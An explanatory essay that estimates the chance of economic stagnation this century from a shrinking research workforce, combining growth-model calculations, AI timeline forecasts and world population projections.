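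β matters more than fertility if the data overstate how quickly research effort grew. In the next table, λ stays at 1 and starting growth stays at 2 percent. If effort really grew by 2 percent a year instead of 4, for example, β is 1.

| β | Effort growth needed for steady 2 percent growth | Growth after 75 years, constant workforce | Growth after 75 years, workforce shrinking 1 percent a year | Ceiling on technology if the workforce keeps shrinking |
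|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 percent | 0.50 percent | 0.30 percent | 2.2 times today's |
| 1 | 2 percent | 0.80 percent | 0.46 percent | 3 times today's |
| 0.5 | 1 percent | 1.14 percent | 0.62 percent | 4 times today's |
| 0 | none | 2.00 percent | 0.94 percent | 7.4 times today's |

In a rival theory, β is 0 and a constant number of researchers can sustain steady growth forever. Davidson compares such theories with the semi-endogenous models and finds that most of them depend on a coincidence. If β is slightly above 0, growth fades, and if it is slightly below 0, growth accelerates without limit. Davidson sees no good reason for β to be exactly 0. He also cites a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs some condition of this kind. The semi-endogenous models need a coincidence too, because they produce steady growth only if the population grows at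 a steady rate. Davidson expects that condition to fail this century, which is why these models predict a slowdown.

Davidson examined a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto that does not rely on the coincidence. When research becomes more rewarding, new firms enter and spread research spending more thinly, which keeps growth steady. Davidson objected that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. The model also implies that banning new firms would make output infinite within a finite time. It still made him slightly more inclined to expect steady growth, since some other balancing process might exist.

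This comparison led Davidson to give the explanation based on population growth a probability of 75 percent. That is the probability that the explanation is right about past growth, not the probability of future stagnation. Someone who accepts the explanation still has to judge how soon research effort will stop growing and whether anything will intervene. MacAskill and Lifland could therefore agree completely about growth theory and still give stagnation very different probabilities. If both accepted Davidson's 75 percent and the rival explanations never led to stagnation, MacAskill's 52 percent would require stagnation in about 69 percent of the cases where population growth is the right explanation, and Lifland's 25 percent would require it in about 33 percent.

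Economists who make long-range forecasts seem less worried about slow growth than the model suggests they should be. Davidson reports a survey in which experts expected world income per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year up to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. In the worked example with a constant workforce, growth averages about 0.9 percent over 75 years. Davidson found that the experts' uncertainty roughly follows a normal distribution, which implies that they gave about a 14 percent chance to growth that low or lower. The survey is weak evidence because the respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, and the questions drew their attention to twentieth-century growth rates, which would make a continuation of the trend seem natural. They were also not asked to assume that AI would never take over research.

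### Ways out that do not need AI

Lifland's estimate is lower partly because he expects a stagnating country to turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement. Mu-Ming Poo, who helped to clone macaque monkeys, gave some support to the technical part of this case in 2018, when he said that no technical barrier to cloning humans remained.

MacAskill considered the same possibility in his book, including cloning scientists of Einstein's ability and training them from childhood. He doubted that societies would allow it. Research effort would have to increase many times over, and he expected laws and social norms to be strictest against the radical methods that could achieve this.

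According to the growth equation, with a β of 2, keeping growth at 2 percent for 75 years requires about 20 times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning. If enhancement only doubled effective research effort in year 75 of the constant-workforce example, growth would jump from 0.5 to 1 percent and take another 50 years to fall back to 0.5. That would not prevent stagnation in the long run, but it could easily postpone it beyond 2100. Lifland's argument is therefore a stronger reason to lower the probability of stagnation this century than to think that growth will continue indefinitely.

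Scientists also take time to raise, so if a country noticed the slowdown and began a programme in 2060, its first enhanced researchers would probably start work in the 2080s. Because ideas cross borders, other countries would share many of the gains without breaking any taboo themselves, which weakens the incentive Lifland relies on. For enhancement alone to lower MacAskill's 52 percent to Lifland's 25, it would have to prevent stagnation in about half of the cases where stagnation would otherwise occur. This seems optimistic, though Lifland had other reasons for his lower figure.

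Attitudes toward milder methods have already begun to change. Mother Jones (2026) reports that embryo screening is spreading even among couples with no known risk of genetic disease, and that start-ups now aim to improve traits such as intelligence. At least one company has said it is committed to germline editing, which changes the DNA that children inherit, although regulators have approved no such therapy. Parents are adopting screening without any threat of stagnation, which is some evidence for Lifland's view of taboos. But screening only lets parents choose among the embryos they have, which is far from enough to increase research effort twentyfold.

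Education is a less controversial way to get more from each researcher. Jones argues that it could permanently replace population growth only if each generation gained more from the same sixteen years of schooling than the one before. He knows of no evidence that schooling works like this. More probably, each generation reaches a similar high level, so education raises research effort only once.

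Longer lives would help more. Jones suggests that if medicine reduced mortality to zero, the population could grow despite low fertility. This growth would eventually stop if women kept having fewer than two children over their lifetimes. At 1.6 children per woman, each generation is 0.8 times the size of the previous one. Even if nobody ever died, the population would level off at five times the size of the first generation, though this would still be much better for economic growth than a population that vanishes.

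High-fertility cultures could eventually make the population grow again. Jones cites Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women have averaged more than seven children each in recent decades. Lifland thinks a few such groups would be enough, because they would eventually make up most of the population. MacAskill is less sure they would keep their high birth rates, because modern secular culture has already drawn some religious groups towards smaller families. He also points out that population growth would take hundreds of years to make a country richer, so people would need some other reason to have large families.

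Even if their birth rates lasted, high-fertility cultures would take a long time to end stagnation. A group of one million people with seven children per woman would grow 3.5-fold each generation if every child survived and stayed in the group, so it would need about seven generations, or roughly 200 years, to reach 6 billion. Such cultures are a good reason to expect stagnation to end eventually, but they do little to lower the chance that it begins this century.

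Davidson also includes artificial wombs and whole-brain emulation (simulating a particular person's brain on a computer) among the technologies that could make the number of researchers grow with the economy again. Artificial wombs would remove one obstacle to larger families, but someone would still have to raise the children. Emulations would avoid that problem because a society could copy a trained scientist as many times as its computers allowed. This would affect growth in much the same way as AI that replaces human researchers, so forecasters should count futures with emulations in the AI branch.

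## Reading the chance of no transformative AI from timeline forecasts

The weight on the 52 and 25 percent chances of stagnation without TAI can be read from an AI timeline. Let F(t) be the probability that TAI arrives by year t. The weight on the No-AI branch at year t is then:

1 − F(t) = P(TAI arrives after t) + P(TAI never arrives)

The probability that transformative AI (TAI) has not arrived by year t is called the tail of the distribution. It shrinks as t gets later, but it cannot fall below the probability that TAI never arrives. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds TAI must therefore give at least a 10 percent chance that it has not arrived by any given date, even if they expect it to come soon if it comes at all.

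The chance of no transformative AI by 2100 suits forecasts about this century, such as MacAskill's and Lifland's. The chance of none by 2060 also matters, because the research workforce could begin to shrink long before 2100.

### Why the median date says little about the tail

People usually sum up a timeline by its median, the date by which they think TAI is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose that in 2026 two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give a median of 2038. Ana is sure that TAI will arrive eventually, and her tail halves every 12 years. Ben sees a 25 percent chance that nobody ever builds TAI. If somebody does, he expects it sooner than Ana, so the other 75 percent of his probability shrinks to a third every 12 years. Their tails are:

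Ana: 1 − F(t) = 2^(−(t − 2026)/12)

Ben: 1 − F(t) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 3^(−(t − 2026)/12)

| Year | Chance of no TAI yet (Ana) | Chance of no TAI yet (Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 79 percent | 77 percent |
| 2038 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 2060 | 14 percent | 28 percent |
| 2100 | 1.4 percent | 25 percent |

Ben would sound slightly more confident about AI than Ana in an argument about the next few years, but he gives the No-AI branch in 2100 18 times as much weight as she does. If both accepted Lifland's 25 percent chance of stagnation without TAI, Ana would put the chance of stagnation this century at about a third of a percent and Ben at about 6 percent.

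If 2060 came without TAI, Ana would still give it a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. Ben would give it only 11 percent, because he would have concluded that TAI would probably never come.

Published timelines often look more like Ben's than their medians suggest. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026, when he wrote. He therefore gives a 10 percent chance that such AI won't have arrived by about 2126, and a higher chance that it won't have arrived by 2100. Readers who saw only the median would probably think he had ruled out a century without TAI.

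Ord thinks a broad distribution is the right response to disagreement among well-informed people, and that single dates cause much of the confusion in debates about AI. People who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, while people with more conservative forecasts stress that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both claims are true under Ord's distribution, but neither helps much in estimating the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2100.

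### How earlier methods produced a tail

Cotra's 2020 draft report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution. It then forecast when a developer could afford that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The comparisons give estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude, and budgets cannot keep growing, nor chip prices keep falling, at the same pace forever. On the most demanding comparisons, training could remain unaffordable for the rest of the century. This is the main reason Cotra left a 20 percent chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040.

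Davidson wanted to know what someone should believe before looking closely at how AI works. Davidson drew analogies between human-level AI and earlier technological developments, and used them to judge how likely success was in any one year of trying. The calculation at the core of this approach works roughly as follows. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance in the next year falls to 1/(N + n), because repeated failure suggests that the problem is hard. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the chance of failing for k more years:

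(N + n − 1) / (N + n + k − 1)

For example, if N is 300 and counting starts in 1956, when the field of AI research got its name, then n is 64 by 2020. The chance of 80 more years without success is then 363/443, or 82 percent, which is close to the 80 percent chance implied by Davidson's central estimate.

Repeating the calculation in 2026 shows the weakness of the method. With n at 70, the chance of reaching 2100 without human-level AI is 369/443, or 83 percent. This is slightly higher than in 2020, because the only new evidence in the formula is six more years without human-level AI. The formula does not account for what AI systems learned to do in those years. Even in 2021, Davidson's own estimate was higher than 20 percent. In his work on economic growth, he put the probability that human-level AI would arrive early enough for explosive growth to begin by 2100 at more than 30 percent.

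Surveys of AI researchers use many people's judgement instead of a model. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

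The probability that the survey leaves after 2100 depends partly on the choice of curve. A gamma distribution, the type the team fitted to individual answers, leaves about 10 percent if it passes through the 2027 and 2047 points. A lognormal through the same points has a longer tail and leaves about 20 percent. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because an average of many people's curves tends to be wider than any single gamma curve.

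The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents gave dates for fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent, while the rest gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The second group gave no probabilities for years after 2063, so their contribution to the tail at 2100 is entirely extrapolated. Their combined answers implied a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who gave dates. A few respondents answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years.

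Samotsvety's members judged the probability for 2100 directly, and their combined forecast implies a 19 percent chance of no transformative AI by then. The close match with Cotra's 20 percent is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because forecasters who follow AI closely very likely knew her report.

| Forecast | Event | Left after 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | TAI | 20 percent |
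| Davidson, 2021 | Human-level AI | 80 percent |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | TAI, barring an earlier catastrophe | 19 percent |
| Grace and colleagues, surveyed in 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10 to 20 percent (fitted) |

Davidson's 80 percent stands out because he set aside most evidence about AI itself. That made some sense as a starting point in 2021, when people disagreed about whether existing methods could lead to general intelligence at all, but it makes much less sense now.

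### How the definition changes the tail

In the same survey, forecasts depended heavily on which event respondents were asked about. Some were asked about HLMI, and others about the full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of full automation only by 2116. The gap is surprising because an occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the two events should arrive at about the same time.

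The survey gives a 10 percent chance of full automation by 2037. Curves through that point and the 2116 median imply about a 55 percent chance that full automation won't arrive by 2100, at least two and a half times the equivalent chance for HLMI. If the chance of stagnation without TAI is 52 percent, as MacAskill estimates, the HLMI answers imply a 5 to 10 percent chance of stagnation this century, and the full-automation answers imply about 29 percent. Most of the difference between Lifland's and MacAskill's estimates could come from the choice between HLMI and full automation, which describe almost the same thing.

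Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but the order of the questions may have contributed. Before answering the question about full automation, people had to consider four specific jobs and name one they thought machines would take over especially late. Their most common answers fell under computing and mathematics, followed by the life, physical and social sciences, so they had just been thinking about jobs they expected to be automated late, many of them in research. In addition, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

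One of the four jobs was AI researcher. Respondents expected machines to master it later than they expected HLMI, although HLMI already includes every task an AI researcher does. These answers are inconsistent, and respondents may overrate the difficulty of their own work. Among those who supplied dates, the typical date by which they gave even odds of automating AI researchers moved about 22 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents also expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, only after HLMI. AI solved one in 2026, so the survey's later dates deserve less weight than they did in 2023.

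A demanding definition of transformative AI can produce an even more extreme forecast. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) considered AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than it costs to employ humans, and that companies have already deployed at scale. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

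| Requirement by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60 percent |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40 percent |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16 percent |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60 percent |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46 percent |
| No derailment by regulation | 70 percent |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90 percent |
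| No derailment by war | 70 percent |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90 percent |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95 percent |

Multiplying these ten probabilities gives 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying so many factors is almost bound to give a low answer. They defend the calculation by arguing that each estimate already assumes a world on course for AGI, with far more chip factories than anyone would otherwise build.

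Much of the list has little to do with research. Human scientists cost well over $25 an hour, so AI could cost more than that and still be cheaper. It could also direct laboratory work done by people, so it wouldn't need cheap robots. And replacing the world's researchers would take far fewer chips than replacing its whole workforce. Without the requirements for cost, robots and chips, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.4 for the software times about 0.38 for avoiding all five kinds of delay. The result is about 9 percent, more than twenty times the original 0.4 percent. This is generous, since AI researchers would still need to be affordable, but it shows how much the requirements for work outside the laboratory lower the original estimate.

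The definition of AGI does not fully explain why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of no AGI by 2043 at 99.6 percent. The judges of the contest they entered used the same wording about cost and tasks, but put the chance of AGI by that date between about 10 and 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast is also a poor guide to the rest of the century, because they expected substantially higher chances of AGI after 2043.

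The best definition for the No-AI branch would describe AI that can take over the work of human researchers. The closest match among the events that forecasters have dated is probably AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", the definition used by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. It covers the intellectual side of research without requiring machines that can drive trucks or perform surgery. It is slightly too easy to meet, because it has no requirement for cost or physical experiments. HLMI covers both, but it also requires AI to succeed at every other kind of work. Full automation of labour is the least suitable of the three, since one hard-to-automate occupation would delay it even if AI had replaced every scientist.

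### What forecasts from 2025 and 2026 leave in the tail

The clearest recent forecast of how likely transformative AI is to arrive late, if at all, comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. In about mid-2025, the 155 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) had a combined median of June 2037. They gave a 25 percent probability to dates after May 2059 and 11.1 percent to dates after 2100, so the remaining probability falls by only a little more than half over the last forty years of the century. A related Metaculus question, on the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent, had a median of October 2050, so a definition based on growth would leave more probability on late dates.

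Forecasters on a much more popular Metaculus question give earlier dates for an easier event. *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the question's criteria, which include passing a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose the machine. A system could pass this test without being able to run a research programme. As of mid-2026, about 1,900 forecasters had a median date of November 2030 and gave a 25 percent chance of a date after October 2036. A lognormal curve through those two dates implies a chance of about 5 percent that the event happens after 2060 and 1 percent that it happens after 2100.

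An older version of the forecast suggests that this curve gives too little probability to late dates. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 and put 1.7 percent of its probability after 2199. The same kind of curve would have put only about 0.5 percent there. Some forecasters evidently kept a small probability for "never" or nearly never, so 2 or 3 percent after 2100 is a better guess than 1 percent.

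Around October 2025, the median on the Metaculus (2020) question was June 2033, and the upper quartile was June 2045. Both dates were later than at the start of 2025, but had moved earlier again by mid-2026. Changes of a few years affect the probability of no arrival by 2100 much less than a small change in the chance of "never" would.

Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts. According to Forethought, he gave a 24 percent chance that such AI would not arrive by January 2037 and about a 10 percent chance that it was more than 25 years away. If the chance that it has not arrived keeps shrinking at the same yearly rate, it falls to about 6 percent in 2060 and 0.5 percent in 2100. If the rate slows as the wait gets longer, as in Ord's distribution, the figures are closer to 7 and 3 percent.

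Kokotajlo now works with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows his median moving from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shows his median for an "automated coder" moving earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a much lower bar than replacing researchers in every field.

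The group's next update shows why extrapolating a trend is little help in forecasting the end of the century. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 if the gain is the speed-up minus 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. Even if each doubling took four times as long, the wait would be only about seven years. No plausible growth rate would delay the automated coder until 2100, so any chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by then has to come from doubts about whether the trend will last and whether coding ability leads to research ability.

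Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, made such an adjustment by hand. The group's model gave him a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He found this too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. This roughly doubled the chance of no automated coder by January 2035, from a little over 10 percent to 20 percent.

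Several other recent forecasts end too early to give a probability that TAI will not have arrived by 2060 or 2100. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in February 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, but he gave no probability distribution. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes an expert panel whose question about broad AI scenarios also ends in 2030. On average, panellists expected 23 percent of the panel to say that the world then most resembled the rapid-progress scenario. That is a prediction about other people's opinions, and even a low number would be compatible with TAI in 2035.

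Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another survey, in which half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent expected it by 2040. The remaining 10 percent is the share of respondents who expected a later date, not the probability that HLMI will arrive later. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. They used the same definition as the researchers surveyed in 2023, who gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, so part of the difference probably comes from who answered.

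The next table lists the forecasts that extend far enough. The Ord entry comes from a lognormal curve drawn through the median and the 90 percent date.

| Forecast | Event | Left after 2060 | Left after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | about 75 percent | about 55 percent |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | HLMI | 34 to 38 percent | 10 to 20 percent |
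| Metaculus, about mid-2025 | Transformative AI | 25 percent | 11 percent |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that doubles the rate of progress | about 26 percent | about 14 percent |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts | 6 to 7 percent | 0.5 to 3 percent |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | General AI that passes set tests | about 5 percent | 1 to 3 percent |

Ord suggests that averaging several experts' distributions is a reasonable way to handle their disagreement. The combined chance of no transformative AI by a given year is then the average of the chances in the individual forecasts. Weighting Kokotajlo, Ord and the Metaculus forecast for transformative AI equally gives about 19 percent for 2060 and 9 percent for 2100. The more sceptical forecasters largely determine this result. If Kokotajlo's figure for 2100 were zero, the average for that year would fall by less than a percentage point.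 Adding the 2023 answers on full automation with equal weight would raise it to about 20 percent.

There is a good case for excluding those answers, since they concern the least suitable event and predate three years of rapid progress. Ord's continued caution is harder to dismiss. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, he still thought transformative AI was probably about a decade away and still argued for broad timelines.

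Kokotajlo's tail also has to be adjusted for possible government bans before it can be used as a weight on the No-AI branch. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible and no government slowed it down, but a world that could build AI researchers and banned them would still belong to the No-AI branch. If p is the chance that the technology is feasible by 2100 and b is the chance that governments block it until then, the tail is 1 − p(1 − b). With p at 98 percent and b at 10 percent, Kokotajlo's tail would rise from 2 to about 12 percent, and the three-way average would rise from 9 to about 12 percent. That is still well below the 20 percent that Lifland used in 2022.

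## Whether AI arrives before the research workforce shrinks

Averaging the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ord and Metaculus gave a 19 percent chance of no transformative AI by 2060 and a 9 percent chance of none by 2100. The No-AI branch consists of the futures in which the research workforce starts to shrink before AI takes over research. The right figure for a stagnation estimate therefore depends on when the workforce starts to shrink, which is also uncertain.

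Let T be the year in which AI replaces human researchers, and D the year in which the research workforce starts to shrink. The chance that the decline comes first is a sum over all the possible decline dates d:

P(D < T) = Σ P(D = d) · P(T > d | D = d)

Each term multiplies the chance that the decline starts in year d by the chance that AI has not arrived by then. If the two dates are independent, the second factor is 1 − F(d), where F(d) is the chance that AI has arrived by year d. Suppose a forecaster spreads 90 percent of her probability over three decline dates and averages the three AI forecasts. If the average chance that AI has not arrived falls at a steady rate, it is about 13 percent in 2080.

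| Decline starts | Chance of that date | Chance of no TAI by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 30 percent | 19 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 2080 | 40 percent | 13 percent | 5.2 percent |
| 2100 | 20 percent | 9 percent | 1.8 percent |

She assigns the other 10 percent to a decline after 2100 or no decline, which adds nothing to the total for this century. The products add up to about 13 percent, compared with 19 percent if she were certain of 2060 and 9 percent if she were certain of 2100.

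### When world population peaks

Population forecasts are the natural starting point for D. In its central projection, UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world's population will peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. It gives an 80 percent chance that the peak comes this century, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. In a UN scenario with lower fertility, the population starts to fall around the early 2060s (Buchholz, *Global population growth is slowing*, 2026).

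The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington expects an earlier peak, with 9.73 billion people in 2064 and a fall to 8.79 billion by 2100, according to its *Health forecasting*. Those figures match a study in The Lancet that used data from 2017, and IHME has since slightly lowered its fertility forecast. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* projects 1.59 children per woman in 2100, compared with 1.66 before. An updated forecast would therefore probably not put the peak later than 2064.

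The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick project the earliest population peak in *Terra Incognita* (2026), and they think global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. A Chinese news report on their paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), gives the peak as 9 billion people in 2056. At the late end of the range, *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, has a central scenario close to the UN's.

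| Projection | Peak year | People at the peak | Chance of no TAI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN DESA | about 2084 | 10.3 billion | 12 percent |
| IIASA | about 2080 | about 10 billion | 13 percent |
| IHME | 2064 | 9.7 billion | 18 percent |
| Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick | 2056 | 9 billion | 21 percent |

The projections differ mostly in their assumptions about births. The UN expects fertility to recover in some countries later this century. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and territories and found that the local trend was downward in 219 of them and levelling off in none. They expect a small rebound at most. The UN's revisions have moved towards earlier peaks, so a peak before 2084 seems more likely than one after it. A peak as early as 2056, though, would require fertility to keep falling almost everywhere.

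Even so, the choice of population forecast matters less than the choice of AI forecast. Moving the peak from 2084 to 2056 raises the chance that TAI has not arrived by the peak from 12 to 21 percent. Switching from Kokotajlo's timeline to Ord's roughly quadruples the chance that TAI has not arrived by 2060.

### When the number of researchers peaks

The research workforce could peak before the population does, because the last decades of population growth will come largely from people living to old age. UN DESA expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to peak in the late 2050s, about 25 years before the population as a whole. The number of men of the same ages should follow a similar path, so the supply of young scientists could start to shrink while the total population is still growing.

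If research stays concentrated in the countries that do it today, population losses in East Asia could shrink the research workforce well before the world's population peaks. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) cites UN projections that by 2100 China's population will fall by 55 percent and South Korea's by 57 percent, while that of the United States will grow by 22 percent, partly through immigration.

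The research workforce would start shrinking later if the share of people doing research rose. Doubling that share worldwide would offset 69 years of a 1 percent annual decline in the working-age population. This seems achievable, because many countries with growing populations still train few scientists. UN DESA expects the working-age population to keep growing until at least 2054 in about 100 countries and areas.

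D could therefore fall anywhere from about 2060 to well after 2100, a wider range than for the population peak. A later date would make stagnation less likely because AI would have more time to arrive.

### Whether stagnation occurs and whether it lasts

AI that arrives after the workforce starts to shrink may still prevent stagnation, because growth fades slowly. In the earlier worked example of the growth equation, with a workforce shrinking by 1 percent a year, growth takes about 8 years to fall from 2 to 1.4 percent, 47 years to reach 0.5 percent and 157 years to reach 0.1 percent. If AI took over research 20 years into the decline, growth would have fallen only to about 0.95 percent. That future belongs to the No-AI branch, but it never stagnates if stagnation means growth below 0.5 percent.

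If L is the number of years growth takes to fall to the chosen threshold, stagnation occurs only if AI has not arrived by year D + L. With an L of 47 years, even a decline that began in 2056 would not bring growth down to 0.5 percent until 2103. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the example starts with growth at 2 percent. Growth should already be slowing by the time the workforce peaks, since research effort will have been rising more slowly for decades.

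How long stagnation lasts depends on the chance of escaping it each year. If AI has a constant chance h of arriving in any year, the average wait is 1/h years.

| Yearly chance of AI once growth has stopped | Average wait | Chance that the wait exceeds a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 50 years | 14 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 200 years | 61 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 years | 90 percent |

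If the yearly chance of escape is constant, Lifland's average of about 600 years of stagnation implies a chance of about 0.17 percent a year, and MacAskill's average of more than a thousand years implies less than 0.1 percent. These figures cover every way out, including AI. Both thought AI was far more likely than that in the near term. Lifland's 80 percent chance of transformative AI between 2022 and 2100 is equivalent to a constant chance of about 2 percent a year, and the 33 percent he attributes to MacAskill is equivalent to about 0.5 percent. Each must therefore expect the yearly chance to be much lower in a stagnant world, or else his average includes a few extremely long stagnations.

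A recovery in births is unlikely to end stagnation quickly. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, cite a projection with a 90 percent chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300. They know of no population that fell to low fertility and then returned to a sustained rate high enough to prevent decline. IHME's data are only slightly more encouraging. Births per woman rose again in 47 countries and territories after falling below replacement, but returned above replacement in just three. In IIASA's central scenario, world population falls only 2.4 percent from its peak by 2100, but then falls 58 percent between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. Its other scenarios for 2300 range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion, so the long-run population is very uncertain.

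### How slow growth could delay AI

The sum over decline dates is simplest when the date AI arrives is independent of the date the research workforce starts to shrink. The two probably aren't independent, because a shortage of researchers could delay AI.

The economist Kevin Kuruc shows in *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (2023) that in the semi-endogenous model, when λ is 1, the level of technology depends only on how many person-years people have lived so far. A smaller population therefore gets the same inventions later. For example, an invention that takes 100,000 person-years arrives after 200 years in a population of 500 and after 1,000 years in a population of 100.

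As in Jones's example, a research workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year never does more than 100 years' worth of research at today's level. If transformative AI requires another 20 years of research at today's level, the shrinking workforce finishes in 22 years, so the decline hardly matters. If AI requires 50 years of research, the workforce takes 69 years, and if it requires 90, the workforce takes 230. If it requires more than 100, AI never arrives. The decline therefore matters much more if AI is far away.

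This calculation treats AI as drawing on the whole research workforce, but AI is one field and can keep growing for a long time by hiring people from other fields. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, a rate that doesn't depend on world population. A shortage of money, chips or energy is likely to limit AI before a shortage of people does.

The most direct estimate of what happens when computing power grows more slowly comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete successfully half the time, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used in training and on the quality of the algorithms.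 Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, and get harder to find as they improve. The long-run result is:

growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of computing power

Here γ, which they put at about 0.45, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training uses 1 percent more computing power. λ and β mean the same as in the growth equation, but for AI algorithms instead of technology as a whole. Because γ and λ/β are constants, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon, and if computing power stops growing, the time horizon eventually does too.

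Whitfill and colleagues also applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows after about 2028. The model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI able to complete them 80 percent of the time will be delayed by seven years. To test the model, they compared larger and smaller versions of two families of open AI models. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, but levelled off a little for the largest versions. If that levelling-off is real, the delays would be longer.

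Researchers can make up for some of the missing computing power. When Whitfill and colleagues counted staff as a separate input, halving the growth of computing power cut time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Their figures imply that if computing power stopped growing but staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every five years instead of every seven months.

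The slowdown model's weak point is its stated assumption that AI cannot speed up its own development without more hardware. If AI systems can find better algorithms using existing chips, progress could continue after investment stalls. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers thought that AI would probably do a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. They expected limits on computing power to slow progress only somewhat, partly because companies would invest more in algorithms. The model is therefore a better guide to worlds where AI stalls before it can do much of its own research, which are also the worlds where stagnation is a danger.

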